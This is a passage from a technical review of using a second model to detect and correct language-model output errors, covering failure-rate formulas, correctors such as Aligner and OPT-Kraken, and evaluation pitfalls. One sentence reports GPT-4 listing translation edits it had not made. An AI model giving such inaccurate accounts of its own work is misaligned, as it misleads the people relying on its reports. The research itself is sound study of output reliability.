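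Despite the warm-up, Aligner often does much more than copy. On average, its corrections more than tripled the length of Claude 2's answers, lengthened GPT-4's by about 60%, and shortened Llama2-70B-Chat's by about a quarter. Such changes may be welcome in a chatbot whose answers are too short or too wordy, but they would be a serious fault in a system that corrects transcripts.

Raunak, Sharaf and colleagues (2023) used a similar design for translation in *Leveraging GPT-4 for Automatic Translation Post-Editing*. They had GPT-4 edit every translation without first checking it for errors. This raised the quality scores and, in one example, removed a repeated phrase, but GPT-4 sometimes listed edits it hadn't made.

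### Calculating the final failure rate

Whether a second model should act on every output depends on how often the upstream model fails. Let $p$ be the share of its outputs that are failures. (The earlier formula for the change in accuracy used $p$ for the share of right outputs.) The other quantities are:

- $c$, the share of failures that the detector flags
- $r$, the share of flagged failures that the second model repairs
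- $f$, the share of good outputs that the detector flags by mistake
- $h$, the share of these false alarms that the second model damages

A failure ends up repaired only if the detector flags it and the repair works, which happens with probability $cr$. A good output ends up damaged only if the detector flags it and the second model spoils it, which happens with probability $fh$. The final failure rate is therefore

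$$p(1-cr)+(1-p)fh.$$

The rescue rate is $cr$, and the regression rate is $fh$. A system without a detector sends every output to the second model, so $c=f=1$.

Suppose that 1% of outputs are failures. One system has a detector with $c=0.7$ and $f=0.1\%$. Its second model repairs three quarters of the failures it receives ($r=0.75$) and ruins every good output it receives ($h=1$). The other system corrects everything with a better second model, which repairs 90% of failures and damages only 1% of good outputs. For 100,000 outputs, the results are:

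| | Correct only flagged outputs | Correct every output |
|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired (of 1,000) | 525 | 900 |
| Failures left | 475 | 100 |
| Good outputs damaged (of 99,000) | 99 | 990 |
| Failures at the end | 574 | 1,090 |
| Final failure rate | 0.57% | 1.09% |

Correcting every output repairs far more failures than correcting only flagged ones, but still leaves the collection worse than it was. The second model would have to damage no more than about 0.91% of good outputs to break even, and no more than about 0.48% to match the system with a detector.

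The values in the first column are realistic. They are close to those of Lin and Du's page-splitting method, which lowered the average score by 15.41 points when they split every page instead of only flagged ones. But a damage rate of 1% is low for a corrector, equal to the lowest rate in Kudryavtsev and colleagues' tests of Gemini on correct transcripts. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, 28 (7.8%) then failed.

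In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly, but after it reviewed all its answers, only 183 were correct. As Reitich points out, GPT-4 could have corrected at most nine answers, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also used the answer key as a perfect detector, letting GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers. It repaired only four of the nine errors, raising the number of correct answers to 195.

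Detecting errors and repairing them are also separate abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected a larger share of their errors than a stronger DeepSeek model. A model that repairs well may therefore need a separate detector. Evaluators testing the whole system should report $c$ and $r$ separately so that they can tell which part to improve if the final failure rate is too high.

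### When correcting everything is better

If failures are common, a missed failure matters more than the occasional damaged output. The table shows the same two systems applied to collections with different failure rates.

| Failure rate before | After correcting flagged outputs | After correcting every output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.01% |
| 1% | 0.57% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 2.47% | 1.45% |
| 50% | 23.8% | 5.5% |

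With these values, correcting every output is better when more than about 2.3% of outputs are failures. If fewer than about 0.19% are failures, even correcting only flagged outputs does more harm than good. The calculation assumes that the other rates stay the same when $p$ changes, which would need to be checked for each new collection.

This helps explain why Aligner can work without a detector. It is meant to make answers more helpful and less harmful, and many of the older open models' answers could be improved in at least one of these ways. If "failure" means any answer that could be better, $p$ may be above one half. The same corrector might be harmful if it were applied to every output of a system that fails only once in a hundred outputs.

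The formula also counts a damaged output as just as bad as an unrepaired failure. If a damaged output is only $w$ times as bad, the total harm is

$$p(1-cr)+w(1-p)fh.$$

Suppose the upstream model invents a whole paragraph in 1% of its transcripts, and the second model typically does damage by changing one word, which is a tenth as bad ($w=0.1$). Correcting everything then does as much harm as a failure rate of 0.20%, while correcting only flagged outputs does as much as a rate of 0.48%. Correcting everything is better whenever $w$ is below about 0.42. But a one-word slip like Gemini's "loss of hearing" in medical dictation could mislead a doctor more than an obvious loop would.

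A second round of correction doesn't necessarily help either. If the system corrects every output again and again, and $r$ and $h$ stay the same, the failure rate approaches

$$\frac{h}{h+r}.$$

With $r=0.9$ and $h=1\%$, this limit is 1.10%. A failure rate of 50% falls to 5.5% after one round and 1.5% after two, while a rate of 1% rises slightly towards the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes the same kind of limit for accuracy and shows that it can lie below the starting accuracy. In its example, Llama3-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell when researchers repeatedly asked it, "Are you sure?" In practice, the failures that remain after the first round are probably harder to repair, so $r$ would fall. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found diminishing returns from longer chains of corrections.

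In some collections, correction helps with some groups of inputs and harms others. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write two answers to each of 1,319 mathematics problems and Qwen 2.5 choose between them. Compared with always using the first answer, this raised accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0%. But on the 134 problems with six or more sentences, it lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 51.5%. A rule based on sentence count could therefore exclude the longest problems from correction without a detector for wrong answers. Reitich chose sentence count after comparing six features on the same problems, so the pattern may not hold for new ones.

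### Correcting during generation

Aligner starts only after the upstream model has finished. By then, an early error may have led to several others, as in Sadi and colleagues' experiment with wrong facts. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects the text during generation. The upstream model writes one sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the upstream model continues from the corrected version.

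Letting the upstream model, rather than the corrector, write the rest of the answer makes better use of what the upstream model knows. On mathematics problems, a 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner improved Llama3-70B-Instruct about as much as a 70-billion-parameter Aligner did. With an 8-billion-parameter corrector, accuracy rose by 3.5 points.

On general questions, answers became more helpful over the first few corrected sentences, but grew wordy and less helpful after further rounds of correction.

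Stream Aligner still passes every sentence through the corrector, so small risks add up. Suppose the corrector damages one good sentence in a thousand, independently each time. The chance that it damages at least one sentence in a 20-sentence answer is

$$1-0.999^{20}\approx 2.0\%.$$

Gao, Ng and Wang (2026), in *Once-More*, also correct during generation but check only passages where the generator was uncertain. Their system works in units, such as sentences or steps of a proof:

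1. The generator writes a unit.
2. The software computes how uncertain the generator was about its tokens. If uncertainty is low, it accepts the unit without a check.
3. If uncertainty is high, a verifier reads the unit and accepts or rejects it. The researchers set the threshold so that about a quarter of units go to the verifier.
4. If the verifier rejects the unit, the generator tries again with the verifier's comments. The software also lowers the probability of the tokens it chose before, especially the uncertain ones, so that it doesn't simply write the same thing.
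5. If the second attempt fails too, the software returns to an earlier accepted point and continues from there.

(Anyone who rebuilds this system should check the uncertainty formula. As printed, it averages $-\log q$ over the five most probable tokens and takes the exponential. That gives 5 when all five have a probability of 20%, but about 40 when one has 96% and the others 1% each, so the score rises with confidence. The description in the paper says the opposite.)

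With Qwen3-14B as both generator and verifier, Once-More raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 48.0% to 55.6%. CRITIC, which corrects finished answers, reached 50.5%. On the 2024 problems from a mathematics contest, Once-More raised accuracy from 26.7% to 36.7%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. Checking after every one, two or four sentences worked about equally well. Checking after every 128 sentences raised accuracy by at most two points over the unchecked model, so the benefit depends on catching errors early.

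The quality of the verifier mattered too. On the science questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 47.5% when it verified its own text, and to 54.0% when Qwen3-14B was the verifier. Accuracy was only 50.0% when Qwen3-14B wrote the text and Qwen3-4B verified it.

The main weakness of correcting only flagged outputs is the trigger. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss errors the generator makes with confidence. It could also miss repetition loops, because each repeat raises the probability of the next one, so the system should test separately for repeated phrases.

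A trigger that catches most errors helps little if the repair is weak. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested an intervention that acts while a model is writing medical answers. The intervention turned 12.58% of all wrong answers into safe ones, and 15.22% of those where it became active. If all the repairs happened where it was active, the trigger reached about 83% of the wrong answers. So $c$ was high but $r$ was only about 0.15, and a better trigger could add very little. The intervention also made some safe answers worse.

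### Cost and delay

Suppose the detector costs $d$ per output and the second model costs $m$, both as multiples of the cost of one upstream output. If the second model corrects everything, each output costs $1+m$. With a detector, the average cost is

$$1+d+m\,\big[pc+(1-p)f\big].$$

In the example with a 1% failure rate, the detector flags 0.8% of outputs. If the second model costs as much as the upstream model, correcting every output would double the cost. Correcting only flagged outputs would add less than 1%, plus the cost of the detector, which is close to zero if it just counts repeated phrases. Correcting only flagged outputs therefore makes a much stronger second model affordable. Even a system that costs 40 times as much as a plain answer, as FINCH-ZK did in one test, would add only about a third to the average cost.

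Correcting only flagged outputs loses much of its advantage when the detector takes a lot of compute, because the detector has to examine every output. Once-More avoids this by using the generator's own probabilities to choose which units the verifier reads. On the contest problems, it used 17–21% fewer tokens than Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly revises its finished answer.

If the budget allows for correcting every output, a larger upstream model is also worth considering. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, raters preferred Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner to Llama2-13B-Chat without it, but Llama2-13B-Chat with Aligner did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat.

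Delay matters most when someone is waiting for the answer. A chatbot usually displays its text as it writes, but with Aligner the reader sees nothing until the draft is complete and the corrector has begun rewriting it. Lou and colleagues report that the first token took ten times as long to appear with Aligner as with Stream Aligner, which needs only one sentence before it starts. Stream Aligner also took 20% less time per token.

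A system that corrects only flagged outputs can have the same problem if its detector needs the finished text. It must either hold back every answer until the check is done or sometimes replace text the reader has already seen. A test that runs during generation avoids most of this delay. For jobs such as converting an archive of scanned pages overnight, the delay hardly matters, and average cost is a better basis for the choice.

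### Checking repeatedly and generating again

The second model can accept or reject outputs instead of correcting them, as in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026). In this scheme, called Repeated Checking with Regeneration, a generator writes an output and $n$ checkers judge it independently. If at least $k$ of them approve, the output goes to the user. Otherwise the generator writes new outputs until one passes. Rejecting a good output adds time but doesn't introduce errors into it, and the replacement has to pass the same checks.

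The scheme has two estimators of the failure rate and cost, which help to choose $n$ and $k$. For the simpler one, let $b$ be the share of generated outputs that are bad, and let $a_g$ and $a_b$ be the probabilities that a single checker approves a good or a bad output. The probability that a good output gets at least $k$ approvals is

$$P_g=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}a_g^{\,i}(1-a_g)^{n-i},$$

and $P_b$ follows from $a_b$ in the same way. If one check costs $q$ times as much as generating an output, then

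$$\text{failure rate}=\frac{bP_b}{bP_b+(1-b)P_g},\qquad \text{cost}=\frac{1+nq}{bP_b+(1-b)P_g}.$$

The denominator is the probability that an attempt passes, so a stricter threshold means more attempts and a higher cost.

Watts and Sokol tested this on a mathematics problem that GPT-4o-mini usually solved at first. When a scripted reply insisted on a wrong answer, the model ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. A checker, also GPT-4o-mini, approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, compared with a prediction of 15.5%. The cost was 6.6 times that of a single unchecked answer, close to the predicted 6.4. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its formulas produce these predictions with a threshold of three. With four, the predicted failure rate would be about 3.7%.)

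The simple estimator treats all bad outputs as equally easy to spot. In reality some are more convincing than others, and the scheme selects exactly those. The second estimator therefore measures a separate approval rate for each output in a sample. Let $b_j$ be 1 if output $j$ is bad and 0 if it is good, and let $P_j$ be its probability of passing. The estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{\sum_j b_jP_j}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

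Very low failure rates look much more expensive under the second estimator. For the mathematics problem, the simple estimator predicts that each tenfold reduction in the failure rate adds 3.8 times the cost of an unchecked answer, while the second predicts 9.9 times. In another test, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password secret, and 3.2% of the accepted replies revealed it. The simple estimator had predicted 2.2% and the second 4.2%.

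Watts and Sokol extrapolate to a failure rate of one in a trillion, at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer to the mathematics problem, but a sample of 100 answers can't support that estimate. Their proof assumes that the output with the highest approval rate is a good one. If the generator occasionally produces a falsehood that every checker accepts, adding checkers makes that falsehood more likely to be the output that passes. Each test used a single prompt, so the results don't show how the scheme works on a mixed collection of prompts.

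For a generator that rarely fails, even one check could be valuable. In the password test, a checker approved 95% of good replies and 18% of bad ones. If 1% of outputs were bad, the simple estimator predicts that one such check would lower the failure rate to about 0.19%, at two and a half times the original cost.

That prediction holds only if each new attempt is independent of the last. Greedy decoding would reproduce the rejected output exactly, and the scheme would run forever if the checkers kept rejecting it. Sampling helps only if the generator sometimes succeeds on that source, and a 1% failure rate may mean that it almost always fails on one source in a hundred. A practical version would limit the number of attempts and then pass the source to a different model.

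## Keeping the second model from damaging good output

A language model told to correct a transcript may do something quite different. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected such failures by giving the model a short prompt to correct text from a speech recogniser and output only the corrected text.

| What the corrector did | Transcript it received | What it returned |
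|---|---|---|
| Refused, as if someone had asked it a question | "where is the nist hotel" | "Sorry, i can't answer this question." |
| Added a comment | "i don't know all of them but i know linden's are" | The same words after "This answer is:" |
| Continued the text | A sentence ending in "by saying" | The same sentence with an invented quotation |
| Returned nothing | A sentence beginning "i discovered and put out a fire" | An empty output |
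| Fell into a loop | "hostess to two guests" | "hostess two two two two two", and so on |
| Edited correct text | "it must remember be one or the other" | "It must be remembered to be one or the other." |
| Replaced one wrong word with another | "their hask capacity" | "their task capacity" |

"It must, remember, be one or the other" is a normal English sentence, so the recogniser had probably left out only the commas. The edit to the correct text looks like an improvement, but it probably changed wording that was already right. Correctors can also loop outside speech recognition. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), one open model looped in 3.37% of its corrections.

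Simple rules can catch several of these failures. A corrected transcript should be about as long as the original, so a length check can catch an empty output, a loop or a long addition, but not a plausible wrong word.

A corrector can damage good text even when told to be careful. Kudryavtsev and colleagues had Gemini correct its own drafts without the audio and told it to leave a passage unchanged when in doubt, but it still spoiled many correct drafts. It also lost specialist terms, which are often the hardest words for a reader to reconstruct. On synthetic recordings from ten scientific fields, the share of these terms that appeared in the transcript fell from 69.0% to 66.1%.

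### Detecting, correcting in steps and verifying

Fang and colleagues' remedy, a framework called RLLM-CF, uses a general language model without further training and without the audio. It has three stages:

1. The model decides whether the transcript contains an error. If it finds none, the software keeps the transcript as it is.
2. If it finds one, the model locates the suspect word, writes down its pronunciation, lists words that sound similar and picks the one that fits the context. It then judges whether it has more confidence in the new version than in the old one. If not, it tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
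3. The model checks that its answer has the required format and that it completed every step. If the answer fails this check, the software keeps the original.

In one example, the recogniser produced "Because he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers". The model flagged "bread" and chose "breed" from the candidates "breed", "bled" and "brand". Working from the pronunciation makes the model less likely to choose a word that fits the sentence but sounds nothing like what the speaker said.

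Fang and colleagues added the stages one at a time and measured the character error rate on AISHELL-1, a collection of Mandarin speech, with DeepSeek-V2 as the corrector.

| Setting | Character error rate | Of which inserted characters |
|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 5.06% | 0.12% |
| Short prompt | 53.10% | 38.76% |
| Error detection first | 8.19% | 2.10% |
| Also correcting in steps | 7.05% | 0.68% |
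| Also trying again if confidence is low | 4.89% | 0.27% |
| Also verifying the answer | 4.69% | 0.20% |

(The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for the last two rows, 4.80% and 4.67%.)

With the short prompt, the corrector made the transcripts about ten times worse, mostly by adding text. Detecting errors first prevented most of this damage, but the transcripts were still worse than with no corrector. The corrector started to help only with repeated attempts. The complete framework lowered the error rate by a relative 7% and used more than three times as many tokens as the short prompt. GPT-4o lowered the rate further on the same transcripts, to 4.32%.

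DeepSeek-V2 flagged 2,043 sentences and, after all the checks, changed 1,568. It fully corrected 383 sentences and introduced errors into 98 that had been correct. The other 1,087 changed sentences still contained at least one error, although Fang and colleagues say that sentences with several errors had fewer overall after the changes.

The 98 spoiled sentences had passed verification, which checks the model's procedure but doesn't compare its answer with the recording. A model can complete every step, use the right format and still choose a word that nobody said. Verification also rejected 347 answers, and the paper doesn't report how many of those were good corrections.

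The first stage, which flags errors, can fail too. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), 235 of the 606 instances the checker flagged were false alarms. A corrector that acts on a false alarm may change text that was right.

### A contract for each repair

Wu and colleagues' system, OPT-Kraken, limits what the corrector may change even after the detector flags an output. It works on optimisation problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make. The upstream model turns a problem described in ordinary language into a mathematical model and code that a solver can run. A repair often has to change both while leaving the rest of each intact.

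Suppose the problem says that the output of product B must be at least two fifths of the output of product A. Multiplying both sides by five gives

$$5B\ge 2A.$$

The upstream model instead wrote $5B\le 2A$ in both the mathematical model and the code. If the factory makes 100 units of A, the problem requires at least 40 units of B, but the faulty version allows at most 40. The code runs and matches the mathematical model, so a test run or a comparison of the two might not reveal the error, and the corrector has to check them against the problem text.

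OPT-Kraken repairs the error as follows:

1. A language model lists the requirements and the data in the problem without seeing the mathematical model or the code. It has to quote the problem text for each entry, and the software discards quotations that it can't find there.
2. The language model then compares everything in several directions. It looks for requirements missing from the mathematical model, for elements of that model that the problem doesn't support, for differences between model and code, and for wrong data in either. Here it finds "at least" in the problem and "at most" in the constraint.
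3. The software chooses the smallest sufficient scope. It can allow changes to the code alone, a local change to the mathematical model and the matching code, or a complete rebuild. A rebuild requires evidence that a local change can't work, for example because a whole group of variables is missing. Uncertainty doesn't count as evidence. A reversed inequality needs only a local change.
4. The software compiles a contract from the finding and from a repair card, a set of rules for one of 24 types of error. In this case the contract permits a change to the direction of the inequality. It protects the numbers 5 and 2, the profits, the capacity limit and everything else in the model.
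5. The corrector proposes a change, and the software compares the old and new versions. If $W$ is the part the corrector may change, $K$ the protected content, $M$ the old model and $M'$ the new one, the conditions are

$$\text{changes}\subseteq W,\qquad M'|_K=M|_K.$$

6. The software updates and runs the code, and a separate request to a language model audits the whole result against the problem. The auditor doesn't see the correct answer or the value that the solver found.

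Only then does the system commit the repair, which means that the new version replaces the old one. If $z$ is the current pair of model and code and $\hat z$ the proposed one, the system keeps

$$\begin{cases}\hat z & \text{if the code runs and the audit passes,}\\ z & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If no repair under these limits succeeds, the system may make one last attempt without a contract, provided there is enough evidence of an error. That attempt must also pass an audit.

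One test run involved a company that makes two dog foods, Meaties and Yummies. A pack of Meaties sells for \$2.80 and costs \$0.40 in grain, \$1.50 in meat and \$0.25 in mixing and packaging, which leaves a profit of \$0.65. The upstream model had the right prices and costs but calculated \$1.15, and it made a similar mistake with Yummies. Under the contract, the corrector could change only the profit formula. With the corrected formula, the monthly profit is \$77,500. The faulty formula would have led to the same production plan but a predicted profit of \$122,500.

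### How well the contract system worked

The main test used 801 zero-shot outputs, which the upstream model wrote without worked examples. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the upstream model and the corrector. Before repair, 359 of the outputs (44.8%) were correct. OPT-Kraken made two of these wrong and corrected 163 of the 442 wrong ones. The table compares OPT-Kraken with simpler correctors and with versions of itself, each missing one part.

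| Corrector | Accuracy afterwards | Rescue rate | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 56.4% | 21.3% | 0.3% |
| One prompt that asks for a check in steps | 57.7% | 25.6% | 2.8% |
| Separate diagnosis, repair and review | 55.8% | 26.7% | 8.4% |
| OPT-Kraken | 64.9% | 36.9% | 0.6% |
| Without the listed requirements and cross-checks | 50.2% | 12.4% | 3.3% |
| Without a choice of scope | 55.7% | 20.6% | 1.1% |
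| Without contracts for local repairs | 57.8% | 24.4% | 1.1% |

A review stage alone doesn't protect good output. The corrector with separate diagnosis, repair and review stages called the language model about as often as OPT-Kraken, but it damaged roughly 30 correct outputs, while OPT-Kraken damaged two.

Of OPT-Kraken's parts, the contracts (the listed requirements and cross-checks) mattered most. Removing them lowered the rescue rate by 12.5 points but raised the regression rate by only half a point, from two spoiled outputs to four. The test therefore shows clearly that contracts help the corrector make successful repairs, but it is much weaker evidence that they prevent damage. All three reduced versions kept the final audit, so how much it contributed to the low regression rate is unknown.

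The later steps, rather than the detector, protected the correct outputs. The detector sent 53 of the 359 correct outputs on for further examination, a false-alarm rate of 14.8%, but 51 of those 53 were still correct at the end.

OPT-Kraken also did well with other models. When GPT-5.6 Sol corrected its own outputs with a single prompt, its rescue rate was 7.9% and its regression rate was 6.6%, so accuracy barely changed. With OPT-Kraken, the rescue rate rose to 29.9% and the regression rate fell to zero. When DeepSeek V4 Flash used OPT-Kraken to correct the outputs of seven other systems, the regression rate never exceeded 1.0%, but the rescue rate was only 10.4–19.1%.

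More than half of the 801 outputs were wrong before repair. In a collection where only 1% are wrong, the same regression rate would be above the break-even point. The rate is also based on only two spoiled outputs, so the true figure could be well under 0.6% or as high as 2%.

The system also takes a lot of compute. It processed about 34,000 tokens per output, 15 times as many as the upstream model used to write it. Most of these were repeated prompt text that the server could reuse. Without them, the system processed about five times as many tokens as the upstream model.

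*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) also supports restricting the language model. It compares two ways to repair machine-written specifications, including logical formulas and planning problems. When a language model diagnosed the faults, the repairs broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%), more than the number of specifications they fixed. When a program with fixed rules diagnosed the faults, the repairs broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%).

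Fixed rules and contracts suit mathematical models and code because software can identify each part and check which ones changed. Ordinary prose is harder to divide up, but a system that corrects transcripts could still use a simple contract. For example, the contract could let the corrector change only flagged words, so that all names and numbers elsewhere are protected.

### When a wrong model gives the right number

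Wu and colleagues count an output as right if the solver finds the expected optimal value or, where the problem calls for it, the expected status, such as "no solution exists". A faulty output can pass this test by luck, so they inspected all 359 outputs that had counted as right before repair. Four (1.1%) had errors that happened not to affect the result.

One of the four left out a requirement to use at least five large boxes. The best solution uses six anyway, so the answer was still 26 boxes. Another set one supplier's minimum order at 100 chairs instead of 10, which didn't affect the answer because the cheapest plan doesn't buy from that supplier. With different prices or quantities, these errors could lead to wrong answers.

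The researchers also checked whether repair had made the models faithful to the problems. Expert reviewers examined 339 outputs before and after repair, without knowing which version they were reading. All 339 had originally given wrong results and been flagged by the detector for further examination. Nine problem texts were too ambiguous to judge. Among the other 330, the number of faithful outputs rose from 9 (2.7%) to 171 (51.8%), and one faithful output became unfaithful. Most of the improvement in accuracy is therefore probably real.

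The blind review covered only outputs that had started out wrong, so the 51.8% doesn't apply to all 801. The 0.6% regression rate doesn't include any initially correct outputs that the corrector damaged without changing the solver's result.

### What to keep when a repair fails

RLLM-CF, OPT-Kraken and the captioning system that Mishra and colleagues built all keep the original text when a repair fails a check. This rule protects the output only from the bad repairs that the check catches. In a smaller test of local repairs with OPT-Kraken, 5 of the 47 edits that the system kept were still wrong.

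Keeping the original when a repair fails works best if the original has some value. A flagged transcript with one doubtful word is usually worth keeping. If the original is a page of loops or an invented paragraph, it is better to show readers a note that the passage is missing. The system should also record that the repair failed, so that nobody later mistakes the original for an output that passed.

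### Over-editing and copying

A corrector can also avoid damage by changing almost nothing. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found this when they trained models to correct machine translations from English into Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. The training data paired translations with versions edited by professional translators. They measured the translation edit rate, roughly the number of edits needed to turn a text into the professional's version, divided by that version's length.

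On literary texts, the unedited translations had an edit rate of 24.98%. Two of the trained correctors made it worse in different ways:

| Corrector | Edit rate afterwards | Sampled sentences it copied unchanged | Sampled sentences that matched the professional's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.85% | 71.5% | 4.0% |
| NLLB-600M | 30.78% | 48.0% | 2.5% |

The sample consisted of 200 sentences that the professionals had changed, so a perfect corrector would have changed every one. NLLB-600M, a translation model, over-edited and moved many sentences further from the professionals' versions. Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, left most sentences unchanged, and seven of its eight successful corrections were to punctuation.

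About half of the professionals' changes were stylistic, and copying those sentences unchanged does little harm. But in 59 of the sampled sentences, the professional had corrected a real error, such as a mistranslation or an omission. Gemma copied 48 of these sentences unchanged and did not match the professional's version in any of the 59.

When Gemma did edit, it often damaged good text. It changed a correct "must buy" to "will buy", and in a sentence about cutting off a cobra's head it turned the word for "cobra's" into a non-word. It edited 23.6% of the sentences in the literary test set, and on average its edits moved them further from the professional's version.

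Counting individual tokens gives estimates of the two usual rates, regression and rescue. Gemma copied 93.5% of all tokens. It spoiled about 7% of the tokens that were already right (the regression rate) and corrected only about 4% of those that needed a change (the rescue rate). A program that copied its whole input would score zero on both.

Wijesiri and colleagues then tested whether they could restrain the correctors during generation. They lowered the probability of every token that didn't appear in the corresponding stretch of the original translation:

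$$\hat p(y_t)\propto p(y_t)\,e^{-\lambda d(y_t)}.$$

Here $d(y_t)$ is 0 if the token appears there and 1 if it doesn't. At $\lambda=0$ the corrector edits freely, and at high values it copies. With Gemma on literary texts, the edit rate fell as $\lambda$ rose, until it matched that of the unedited translations. No setting meaningfully improved on them. NLLB-600M over-edited so heavily that even its best setting left an edit rate of 29.59%.

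The same method helped when the translations contained more real errors. On a set with an edit rate of 59.19%, Gemma lowered the rate to 56.89% without the penalty and to 55.21% with $\lambda=2$. At $\lambda=5$ the rate rose to 58.55% because Gemma copied bad translations. Anyone who uses such a penalty therefore has to tune it on examples from the collection they are correcting.

Relaxing the penalty where the corrector was confident didn't help. Gemma was almost as confident in its unnecessary edits as in its correct ones, with average probabilities of 0.80 and 0.81. The researchers suspect that the professionals' edits were too inconsistent to learn from, because different editors treated similar sentences differently.

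GPT-5.2, a much larger model, also over-edited. Wijesiri and colleagues asked it to decide which of 200 literary translations needed editing, and then to edit only those. It chose to edit 192, including 48 of the 54 that the professionals had left unedited, and the edit rate rose from 28.82% to 36.75%. This error detection step, which prevented most of the damage in RLLM-CF, offered almost no protection here.

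Some correctors rarely edit even without special training. Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that when the open model Voxtral corrected its own speech transcripts without the audio, it reduced the number of errors in only 1.5–3.8% of the faulty transcripts. The figure for Gemini was 24.2–27.8%. Comparing the two models only by the damage they do would favour Voxtral, even though it improved very few transcripts.

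The corrector with the lowest regression rate isn't necessarily the best. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the single prompt made one correct output wrong and OPT-Kraken made two wrong, but OPT-Kraken fixed 69 more wrong outputs than the single prompt did.

A detector can make a corrector look safer than it is, because outputs that never reach the corrector count as undamaged. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) tested a system that sends 54.1% of its draft answers to financial questions for repair. Over all drafts, the system met 14.6% of the requirements that the drafts had missed and damaged 2.1% of those that the drafts had met. Among the drafts sent for repair, the figures were 20.3% and 5.3%. The figures for all drafts describe what users receive, and the figures for repaired drafts show what to expect if the detector flags more outputs.

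## Measuring whether the repair is real

A second model can lower the average error rate without restoring any missing words, for example by deleting the repeated text from a loop. The tests below distinguish such results from real repairs. The first three need only the outputs and scores that an evaluator already has, so it makes sense to start with them. Most of the others need new runs or new data.

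| Test | Cosmetic result it exposes |
|---|---|
| 1. Score every source, even if the system produced nothing usable | An average that rises because the worst outputs have left it |
| 2. Check what the scoring software does with broken outputs | A score that comes from the software's clean-up or default answer |
| 3. Score failures separately from ordinary outputs | A small average gain that hides unrepaired or new failures |
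| 4. Delete the repeats with a simple rule | An error rate that falls only because the text is shorter |
| 5. Run the upstream model again | A gain that doesn't need a second model |
| 6. Give the second model the source without the faulty text | A "correction" that is really a fresh transcription |
| 7. Withhold the source | Plausible text that the second model could have guessed |
| 8. Freeze all settings and test on new data | A gain that exists only on the sample used for tuning |
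| 9. Count changes in both directions and compute an interval | A gain that could be due to chance |

### Keeping failed outputs in the average

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 pages score 95 out of 100 and the other 50 have collapsed to a score of 10. The average is 90.75. The second model then returns an empty page for each of the 50. If the evaluator leaves out empty pages, the average rises to 95. If it scores them as zero, the average falls to 90.25. Only 90.25 is right, because the second model repaired nothing and removed the little text that was there.

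Lin and Du therefore gave failed pages a score of zero. Pages that their method couldn't split stayed in the average with their original text. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting tasks, also gives zero to any run that fails because of the model, including runs that end with an empty or malformed answer. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models build financial spreadsheets. They also gave failed runs zero, and reported the average over completed runs as a secondary figure. They capped the score of any spreadsheet with a serious structural error. One spreadsheet passed 96% of its checks, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years, so it received 40 points instead of 60.

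Leaving out failures can be reasonable when a study isn't evaluating a repair. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that read page images silently correct misspelt words. It compared each model's errors on clean and altered versions of the same documents, including only documents where the model succeeded on every version. One small model, Gemma4-E2B, failed on 29.6% of its Chinese outputs, mostly through repetition, so its scores cover only 255 of 500 documents. Using the same rule to evaluate a repair would leave out nearly half the documents, including the ones that most needed repair.

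An empty transcript has a character error rate of 100%, but a wrong transcript can have a higher one. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition*, Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan describe a model, InternVL3.5-8B, that wrote fluent Urdu unrelated to the handwriting and had an error rate of 106%. Deleting everything it wrote would have lowered the rate to 100%. Evaluators should therefore report the average score together with the number of sources that ended up with a usable output. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) recommends this for a benchmark in which some runs end without a valid file.

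### When the scoring software does the repairing

Scoring software is often built to read a fixed format such as JSON, which uses brackets and quotation marks to separate the parts of a text. A strict program cannot read a file with even one missing bracket. More lenient software may make a broken output readable before scoring it.

In *TEMPLAR*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at what such a clean-up can hide. They had models write templates for radiology reports, with a list of possible values for each field. A strict program rejected 115 of 409 outputs, 78 of them because the text broke off. A lenient program then kept the complete parts and discarded the broken end. In the recovered outputs, 80.7% of the listed values were duplicates, compared with 5.0% in outputs that had passed the strict program. One list had 1,719 entries but only six different values, because the model had written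 one of them 1,714 times.

Removing the duplicates shortened that list from 226,751 characters to 635. The result would pass as repaired if an evaluator counted only readable files or loops. Hu and colleagues claim only that the clean-up preserves every distinct value the model generated. It can't supply any fields the model failed to reach because the loop had used up its output. To find out whether such fields are missing, an evaluator would have to compare the template with the reports it should cover.

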